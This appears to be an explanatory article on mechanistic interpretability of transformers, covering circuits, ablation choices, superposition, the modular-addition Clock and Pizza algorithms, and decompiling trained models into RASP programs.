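# Readable circuits in trained transformers: when they emerge, how separate they stay and how complete they must be

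## How a transformer becomes a graph, and what a circuit is

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes.

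Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model learned in training by examining its weights and the signals that pass through it. They often represent the model as a graph, a diagram of parts joined by arrows, and look for a circuit, which is a small piece of the graph that explains one behaviour.

### The residual stream

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers with a few hundred entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the total into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the prediction.

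A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. A head compares the stream at the current position with the stream at each position so far, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions, weighted accordingly, to the current position. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head draws from, while separate value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. The MLP multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, its neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. It applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron, multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the stream's size, and adds it to the stream.

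Heads and MLPs never overwrite the stream. They only add to it, so the total at the end is a plain sum:

final stream = token embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, based a method of analysis on this sum, and much later work on circuits builds on that method. Every component begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix. Since the stream is a sum, that product splits into one term for each earlier component. A researcher can therefore multiply the output matrix of a head in layer 2 by the input matrix of a head in layer 30 to get "virtual weights", which describe how the first head feeds the second across the 27 layers between them. Normalisation complicates this a little, because transformers rescale the stream before each component uses it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that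 step into the neighbouring matrices, leaving a single scaling factor that varies with the input.

### Counting nodes and edges

In the computation graph, each node is a component, and an edge runs from one node to another whenever the first node's output is part of the second node's input.

A model with two layers, each with two heads and one MLP, gives a graph of eight nodes: the token embedding at the bottom, the lower layer's heads A1 and A2 and its MLP M1, the upper layer's heads B1 and B2 and its MLP M2, and the output at the top. The embedding feeds all seven other nodes. A1 and A2 run in parallel and cannot feed each other, so each has five outgoing edges, to M1, B1, B2, M2 and the output. M1 has four outgoing edges, B1 and B2 have two each, and M2 has one, for a total of 26 edges in the graph.

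The nodes can also be individual neurons instead of whole MLPs. If the stream has 64 entries and each MLP has 256 neurons, the same model has 518 nodes and 68,621 edges, nearly all of them from a neuron in M1 to a neuron in M2. Only the granularity, the size of the chosen nodes, has changed. Nodes can be layers, heads, neurons or, with more work, learned features and pieces of weight matrices.

Real models show the same jump. The language models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

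Even at a fixed granularity, the number of edges depends on how they are counted. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with twelve layers of twelve heads, is the standard test case for circuit research. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives it 32,491 edges, which is the total under the counting rule above if each edge into a head counts three times, once each for the query, the key and the value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives 2,041, the total if all twelve heads of a layer share one receiving end. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives 10,296, which matches a count of only the edges that run from an earlier head or MLP into a head. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of every node, and the graph for one kind of short sentence grows to about 590,000 edges. A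 claim that a circuit uses "one per cent of the edges" therefore means little unless the reader knows which graph was used.

### What a circuit is

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. In practice, a circuit is a claim that particular nodes and edges, at a chosen granularity, produce a chosen behaviour. The subgraph can be very small. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), a program searched GPT-2 small for the subgraph that completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges.

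The best-known example is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model that had attention heads and no MLPs. Suppose the text has already contained the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and "Durs" has just come up again. The model should predict "ley", and it gets there as follows:

1. At the first "ley", a head in the lower layer copies information about the preceding token into the stream. The stream at that position now holds a trace of "Durs".
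2. At the second "Durs", a head in the upper layer searches for positions that carry a trace of "Durs" from the token before. It finds the first "ley".
3. The same upper head copies "ley" forward, which raises the score of "ley" as the next token.

The graph of this circuit has four nodes: the embedding, the lower head, the upper head and the output. The upper head needs the edge from the lower head to determine which positions to attend to. Elhage and colleagues tested this account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the statistics of English don't help, and the upper heads still attended to the right positions.

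They later corrected one of their diagrams because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected版 diagram showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic circuit remained, but it was not quite the whole mechanism, even in a toy model.

Nobody designed this circuit. Training rewarded only correct prediction of the next token, and two heads working together turned out to be a good way to achieve it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) makes the same point about AI capabilities in general: developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Here, "emergent" means only that a structure exists although no one built it in or directly rewarded it. Some authors also use the word for abilities that appear suddenly during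 training, which is a separate claim.

### Three ways to remove a part

In ablation, researchers test whether a node matters by removing it and seeing how the model's output changes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no blank value for a missing component, so researchers have to replace the component's output with something. They usually use zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input.

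A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a head adds a single number to the score of the correct answer, and that this number is 8, 10 and 12 over three equally common inputs, averaging 10. On the input under study, the head adds 12 and the rest of the model contributes −9, so the score is +3. The model answers correctly whenever the score is positive.

| Ablation | Value in place of 12 | New score | Apparent effect of the head |
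|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −9 | 12 |
| Mean | 10 | +1 | 2 |
| Resampling, when the draw is 8 | 8 | −1 | 4 |

The head looks indispensable under zero ablation but minor under mean ablation, where the model still answers correctly. Under resampling, the model answers incorrectly one time in three, when the draw is 8.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the disagreement by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation from it. In this example, the output of 12 is an average of 10 plus a deviation of 2. Zero ablation removes both parts, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resampling replaces the deviation with one from another input. In a purely additive model, resampling would agree with mean ablation on average. Real models have nonlinear steps after the head, so the two methods give different average results.

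Which ablation to use depends on what one wants to learn. Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant, which can be useful or unwanted. If a head always outputs some name, mean ablation removes only the name's identity and keeps the information that a name is coming. The result also depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues studied sentences with a repeated name, and averaged over sentences with three different names so that the average would not carry information about the repetition. Conmy and colleagues mostly resample, citing the argument that both zeros and averages can put the network into states that no real input would produce.

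The choice of replacement matters most when researchers keep a circuit and ablate everything else, because nearly the whole model is then replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the three replacements gave results within seven percentage points of each other when only the components that seemed necessary for a prediction were removed. When only those components were kept, the model still made the prediction in 33 per cent of cases under zero ablation and 3 per cent under resampling. The higher figure overstates how well the circuit works alone, because zeroing the rest of the model also removes components that suppressed the answer.

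### Superposition

Individual neurons are also hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions. A feature is something the model represents, such as "this text is French" or "a bracket is open".

Two neurons are too few to give each of three features its own neuron, but they can represent the features as three arrows in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Projecting the neurons' current state onto a feature's arrow, and setting negative results to zero, gives a reading of that feature. If only one feature is active, its own arrow gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which becomes zero, so all three readings are correct. If the second and third are active together, the state is (−1, 0) and each of them reads 0.5, half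 its true strength. The scheme therefore works well when features are rare enough that they are seldom active together. However, the first neuron is hard to interpret on its own, because all three features change its value.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks learn arrangements like this on their own. The networks had only two dimensions for five features, and they represented more of the five as the features became rarer. Language models are under strong pressure to do the same. Elhage and colleagues note that halfway up a fifty-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one, and all of their outputs have to pass through it.

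Still, Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to many things are common, but they can arise for other reasons, even in networks with more neurons than they need. There is also good evidence that neurons can make compact circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether Meta's Llama 3.1 8B matched a verb to a singular or plural subject. Circuits were about a hundred times smaller when they used the neurons' values inside the MLP, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, than when they used the entries of the MLP's output. A compact circuit may still be impossible for a person to follow.

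### Four claims that need separate evidence

Writing about circuits often conflates four claims: that a model has a graph, that part of the graph is readable, that this part is modular, and that it accounts for the behaviour being studied.

A transformer's graph follows from its architecture, so even an untrained model with random weights has one.

A circuit is readable if a person can describe its nodes and edges as steps of an algorithm and use that description to correctly predict what the model will do on new inputs. The induction circuit meets both conditions, judging by the random-token test.

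A part of a model is modular if removing it harms the task it performs but spares others. Li and Subramani tested this for six tasks in five models. With heads and MLPs as nodes, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. Removing most of these circuits did considerable harm, but it harmed all the tasks because the circuits largely consisted of the same MLPs. With neurons as nodes, the circuits became specific to their tasks but varied much more between examples of the same task. The neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up a median of 3.9 per cent of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6 per cent for heads and MLPs. A circuit's importance to a task is therefore poor evidence that it is modular, and whether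 it appears modular can depend on the size of the components chosen as nodes.

Finally, a circuit accounts for a behaviour to the extent that it reproduces what the full model does when the rest of the model is ablated. Researchers measure this with a faithfulness score. A readable circuit can still fall short on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small can be read as a simple procedure (find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other), but they report that it failed the hardest of their tests. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee readability either, since the full model is unreadable even though it reproduces its own behaviour perfectly.

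Three questions remain: when training produces readable parts, how cleanly those parts separate from the rest of the model, and how to judge what is missing when a circuit captures only some of a behaviour.

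## An algorithm read from the weights: modular addition

Modular addition is the task for which researchers have the fullest account of what a small transformer learned. The sum of a and b modulo p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, a three-hour meeting that starts at ten ends at one, because 10 + 3 is 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo p = 113. The model reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and a residual stream of 128 entries. Each number is an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained the model on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible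 questions and tested it on the rest.

The model soon answered every training question correctly but still failed on questions it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". A lookup table of the training questions couldn't answer unseen ones, so the weights had to contain a more general method.

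### Addition as rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to p − 1 sit around a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, and it sets how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and since a full turn leads back to the start, the remainder takes care of itself. Writing w for 2πk/p, the method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights goes as follows:

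1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products, which gives the angle of a + b:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
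   Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants stored in the weights, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The model adds up the results for a few frequencies, so that, apart from a weight on each frequency,
   score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over the chosen k.

Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The right answer is 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency k = 1, the number 3 sits at 154 degrees and 5 at 257 degrees. Their sum is 411 degrees, or 51 degrees after a full turn, which is where the number 1 sits. The scores are:

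| Answer c | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | **1** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | **3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. With all three frequencies, the scores are 3 and −0.5, because each frequency gives its high scores to different wrong answers. The extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is larger. With p = 113 and k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. At k = 35 it scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

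Step 2 requires multiplication. An MLP can't multiply directly, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In this model, two of the four heads produce such products, each at a single frequency. The other two mainly amplify the embedded sines and cosines.

### Evidence for the reading

Nanda and colleagues first analyzed the weights with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and gives the strength of each. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the embedding had appreciable strength at only six. Later parts of the model made significant use of five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Projecting the neurons' activity onto the direction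 for cos(wc) at k = 14 gave 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which is very nearly a multiple of the formula in step 2.

Weights can have a pattern that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores made the model much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP's output, the loss (the penalty for giving low probability to the right answer) rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Four more models that started from different random weights followed the same formula, with different sets of three or four key frequencies.

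The algorithm doesn't explain everything the model does. The sum of cosines explains 95 per cent of the variance in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and 79 don't. Most of the unexplained part seems to be noise in this model, because deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. That is good evidence for the algorithm, but it also means that the formula describes a slightly better model than the trained one.

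The cosine formula fitted some other models less closely. One model, trained on 80 per cent of the questions, had only two key frequencies. The formula explained 64 per cent of the variance in its scores, even though the model answered more than 99.95 per cent of questions correctly. Models trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, spread their embeddings over many frequencies.

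### The circuit forms before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the finished model's key frequencies, they looked for them at earlier points in training. They measured how well the model did with only those frequencies in its scores, and how well it did on the training questions with those frequencies removed.

For the first 1,400 epochs the model memorised, and the key frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on unseen questions stayed flat. Its performance on those questions improved suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers faded from the weights. The circuit had been forming gradually before accuracy jumped, so someone watching only test accuracy would have dated it thousands of epochs too late.

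Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, drove this shift. Once the general method works, it gets the same answers as memorisation with smaller weights. Without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation, the models never generalised. Models that saw at least 60 per cent of the questions generalised without the delay and still learned the same algorithm.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why each neuron settles on one frequency, using two-layer networks without attention. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. He and colleagues proved that the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best initial alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows exponentially faster than the others. The random starting weights therefore determine which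 frequencies a network ends up with, but not the overall form of the solution, since the neurons always became single waves in their experiments.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether training always finds this algorithm, which they named the Clock. Using p = 59, they compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, so that its heads could no longer multiply. The second model also placed the numbers on circles, but used them differently to compute the answer.

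They called its method the Pizza. The model averages the two embedded points, which gives the midpoint between them. That midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the line's direction depends only on a + b. To find the answer, the model has to work out which line the midpoint is on, as if finding which slice of a pizza it had landed in. This takes only absolute values, which are easy to build from the ReLU function in the MLP (it keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero). The score at each frequency becomes

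|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The new first factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. In the example with p = 7, 3 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same answer, and the Clock gives it a score of 3 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 3 for 4 + 4 but only 1.75 for 3 + 5, where the runner-up gets 0.22. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is near the centre, and that frequency gives every answer nearly the same score. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the constant-attention model's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles it was 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

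Zhong and colleagues then trained many models with attention ranging from constant to fully learned. Among those with circular embeddings, the solution switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, and wider models needed stronger attention to switch. But only 34 per cent of the accurate one-layer models had circular embeddings by a strict test, and the share was 12 per cent or lower for models with two to four layers. Some of the rest had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms these models used. Even this task therefore has several solutions, and a later section discusses how often a behaviour has more than one circuit.

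Both accounts treated the MLP as a black box whose inputs and outputs they could describe. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it works in the constant-attention models. Each neuron contributes something like the area of one thin rectangle, and all the neurons of one frequency together approximate the area under a curve. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), the quantity the model needs. In their main model, the approximation was off by 3 to 5 per cent. The best error bound they could prove from the weights alone, without running every input, was 48 to 70 per cent. They attributed the gap to not fully understanding how the rectangles' errors cancel.

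They also found that the Clock formula fitted the total scores of this supposed Pizza model better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against 86. A weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, was enough to cause this. It helps exactly where the Pizza's midpoint is too close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues had seen matching circles in their embeddings but judged them unimportant, because those circles alone gave only 16.7 per cent accuracy.

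### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders for several divisors with no common factor determine a number. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only one candidate belongs to both sets.

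A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller divisors to use, but waves can approximate their effect. In the table above, frequency k = 1 gives positive scores to the answers 0, 1 and 2, k = 2 to 1, 4 and 5, and k = 3 to 1, 3 and 6. Only 1 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets and prove that such wave-like neurons are active only on them or on combinations of them.

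They also prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. In the networks they trained, with and without attention, the number of frequencies grew this slowly across moduli of very different sizes. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks favoured frequencies that match exact remainders, as the theory would suggest.

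This doesn't refute Zhong and colleagues, because the two groups have different criteria for when two networks run the same algorithm. For McCracken and colleagues, they do if both narrow down the answer with several frequencies. Zhong and colleagues compare the quantities computed along the way, so they treat computing a midpoint and adding angles as different algorithms.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute those intermediate quantities too. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' own Clock models and found that, for a given frequency, the inputs to its neurons formed a filled disc, as in a Pizza model, rather than the circle that a pure Clock would produce. After training 703 networks of each of four designs, they concluded that the pure Clock does not arise in practice. On a measure of where neurons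 respond most strongly, the constant-attention and learned-attention networks were only about 0.03 apart, compared with 0.29 for the two most dissimilar designs.

Yet the distance was 0.78 on one of Zhong and colleagues' original measures, which compares how sensitive the scores are to each of the two inputs. Individual networks of the two kinds overlapped on this measure, but the groups clearly differed. The results support a shared strategy and a largely shared geometry, but learned attention may still affect the computation.

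### Multiplication in the right order

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on modular multiplication also grokked, but without the handful of key frequencies seen in addition. Their weights were biased towards either sines or cosines, with strength spread across the frequencies.

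Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, showed that this impression came from listing the numbers in their usual order. Multiplication modulo a prime turns into addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7 the base can be 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 3 by 5, we add their exponents, 1 and 5, to get 6. Because the powers repeat every six steps, an exponent of 6 is equivalent to 0, which stands for 1. This matches direct multiplication, since 15 leaves a remainder of 1. The exponent of a number is called its discrete logarithm.

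Nguyen trained a transformer on multiplication modulo 113 with the same design and settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. He then applied the Fourier transform to the embedding twice, first with the numbers in ordinary order and then in order of their exponents:

| Measurement | Ordinary order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's frequencies (0 is even, 1 is fully concentrated) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
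| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The model appears to turn each number into sines and cosines of its exponent and add the exponents on a circle. The evidence is weaker than for addition, because Nguyen reports the frequency content of the weights and neurons but no ablations of those frequencies. The same pattern appeared for ten primes, and for about 80 per cent of random starting points at p = 113.

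The two columns describe the same model in different bases, where a basis is the set of elementary patterns in which the researcher writes the weights. Even the addition circuit is invisible in the wrong basis. If the nodes are heads and MLPs, Nanda and colleagues' model has only four heads and one MLP, and all five take part in the computation. The algorithm becomes visible only when the nodes are frequencies instead. So when researchers find no readable circuit, they have ruled one out only in the bases they tried.

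The order in the weights is unlikely to be an artifact of a cleverly chosen basis, because the order of exponents comes from number theory and Nguyen did not adjust it to fit the weights. A random reordering of 112 numbers would almost certainly have left the frequencies as evenly spread as before.

Finding the basis is harder. Mathematicians had worked out the right one for addition and multiplication long before anyone trained a transformer. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) note in *A Toy Model of Universality* that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition, and they had to look for other patterns when they studied other operations. Researchers can disagree about the basis even when the mathematics is available. For networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list), Chughtai and colleagues described the solution in terms of matrices that represent the permutations,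 but later work cited by McCracken and colleagues found circuits built on cosets instead. Most of what language models do has no comparable theory to suggest where to look.

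## When a trained transformer can be rewritten as a short program

The addition circuit becomes readable only in a basis of sines and cosines. Tasks such as copying, sorting and counting are easier because people naturally describe their solutions in terms of which token is at which position, and the input already comes in that form. Researchers have a small programming language for writing such solutions, and since 2026 they have also had a method that turns some ordinarily trained transformers into programs in that language.

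### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language) so that each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A RASP program works on a whole sequence at once, mainly with these operations:

- An elementwise operation applies a function at each position separately, as an MLP does. Adding 1 to the sequence 0, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3.
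- "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as having the same token. This corresponds to the comparison of queries and keys in an attention head.
- "Aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions, which corresponds to the mixture of information that the head adds to the stream.

To reverse the word "hey", a program selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end and aggregates the token there, which gives "yeh". To find what share of the letters in "banana" are a, a program selects every position and averages a sequence that has 1 at each a and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.5. A program can't loop until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

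For one counting task, Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program and trained a two-layer transformer to reproduce both the right answers and the program's attention patterns. The transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs directly into transformer weights. Going from weights to a program is harder. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) noted that nobody had a clear way to map an arbitrary transformer to a RASP program, so they constrained transformers during training to make their weights convert exactly to Python code.

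RASP has also been used to predict when transformers trained on short inputs will work on longer ones, which they often fail to do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gave RASP programs for tasks such as counting and copying, and conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task at every length. Even if the conjecture correctly predicts when transformers generalise, their trained weights might not implement that program.

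### From weights to a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for extracting the program from an ordinary trained model. The method uses a dialect of RASP in which attention can vary in degree, as it does in a real transformer.

The translation starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. The residual stream begins as the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so a first-layer head's attention score between two positions splits into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. For the first term, the researchers multiply the embedding, query and key matrices into one table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry shows how strongly the head attends from one token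 to another. A person can read this table, whereas single entries of the residual stream usually mean nothing.

The head produces two new variables, an average of tokens and an average of positions, and the next layer handles these in the same way. Each MLP becomes an elementwise function, and further tables convert the variables into scores for the possible outputs. A model with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines: four comparisons, two averages, one elementwise function, five sets of scores and a line that adds up the scores to make a prediction.

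The program has a separate variable for every path through the model, so it grows rapidly as layers are added. In a model with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten if the MLPs are also split by input. The number of comparisons grows about a hundredfold per layer, because heads compare variables in pairs. A one-layer model of this kind becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

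The translation is exact only if the layer norm, the rescaling step before each component, is linear. Huang and colleagues therefore replace its varying factor with a learned constant and check whether the model still behaves as before. They cite evidence that language models can run with a constant factor, with little loss in performance, after some fine-tuning. If a model depends on the varying factor, the method cannot translate it.

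The next step prunes the edges by giving each one a gate and training all the gates together to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. The method replaces what a removed edge carried with a constant vector, as in mean ablation, but it trains the constant to best preserve the model's behaviour, which makes the test more lenient. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole components and then splits only those that remain into separate paths.

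Finally, the method replaces the learned tables and functions with simple primitives from a library, such as "attend to the same token", "attend to the previous position" or "keep only the largest value", wherever the program still agrees with the model about as well as before. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the comparisons, 30 per cent of the output tables and 19 per cent of the MLP functions. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

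Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if a program agrees with the model on at least 90 per cent of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that does. A program agrees on an input only if it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training, so one wrong token in a long answer is a mismatch. They apply the threshold before the last step, which replaces the learned parts with primitives. After that step, two of the published programs fell to 80 and 86 per cent, although another program for each of those tasks stayed above 90.

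### Copying a string

One of the extracted programs copies strings in which no token occurs twice. It comes from a model with two layers and one head in each. Suppose the input is a start marker, the string 7, 3, 9, and a separator. The model should then produce 7, 3, 9 and an end marker. The program works like this:

1. Each position selects the position just before it and stores the token from there as a note. The 7 gets a note of the start marker, the 3 a note of 7, the 9 a note of 3, and the separator a note of 9.
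2. The latest position selects the position whose note equals the latest token, and fetches the token there. At the separator, a special rule selects the note of the start marker instead.
3. The fetched token gets a high score, and a constant gives the end marker a lower one.

| Latest token | Selected position | Next output |
|---|---|---|
| separator | the 7, with a note of the start marker | 7 |
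| 7 | the 3, with a note of 7 | 3 |
| 3 | the 9, with a note of 3 | 9 |
| 9 | the separator, with a note of 9 | end marker |

In the last row the match is the separator, so no number scores highly and the end marker wins.

An automatic procedure produced this induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues had earlier found by hand. Every operation in it came from the library, and the program's output matched the model's on 94 per cent of inputs of up to 150 tokens. A circuit drawn position by position would be much larger, because the matching token could be anywhere in the string and every position would need its own edges to the output.

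If the model works like this program, copying should fail when a symbol appears twice with different symbols after it. For example, if 3 is followed once by 9 and once by 5, two positions have a note of 3, and the program has no rule for choosing between them. Huang and colleagues also trained models to copy strings of only two symbols, where repeats are unavoidable. Even the best of these models copied none of the longest strings correctly.

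In a harder version of the task, tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. The model learned to match on two tokens instead of one, and after 3,300 training steps it did this by adding two separate matches together. The algorithm kept changing after that, although accuracy barely did. By the end of training, an MLP was combining three tokens into a single representation before the comparison.

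### Which models became programs

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and counted them as generalising if they were at least 90 per cent accurate on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as sorting. In others, the model had to predict which symbols could come next in a string from a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a rule.

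| Tasks | Generalising models decompiled | Other models decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying with repeats, and parity, the task of determining whether a string has an even number of 1s.

Many of the successful programs are very short. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line and the 16,201,616-line translations both shrank to the same three-line program. It averages the tokens at all positions to get each character's share of the string, and uses these shares as the scores. Ten models trained from different random starting points gave seven different pruned graphs for this task, but all seven reduced to a single program.

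A four-line program handles brackets nested up to four deep. It needs the number of brackets currently open, but averaging gives only shares, and the same share means different counts in strings of different lengths. The start marker solves this because it occurs exactly once, so its share corresponds to a count of one. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker.

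### Generalising models that stayed unreadable

These results support a link between generalisation and readability, but generalisation doesn't guarantee readability. The five generalising models that the method failed to decompile were all 100 per cent accurate even on the longest inputs. All five failed at the layer norm. When a constant factor replaced it, none matched its original model on as many as 90 per cent of inputs.

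One of the five failures is the model for brackets nested up to three deep, although the models for depths of two, four and twelve were all rewritten as programs. Depth three is probably not the only one without a short program. More likely, this network happened to use the varying factor in its computation, which the method can't express. Another failure, on strings whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0, fits earlier theoretical work showing that the RASP dialect most closely tied to length generalisation can't express this language.

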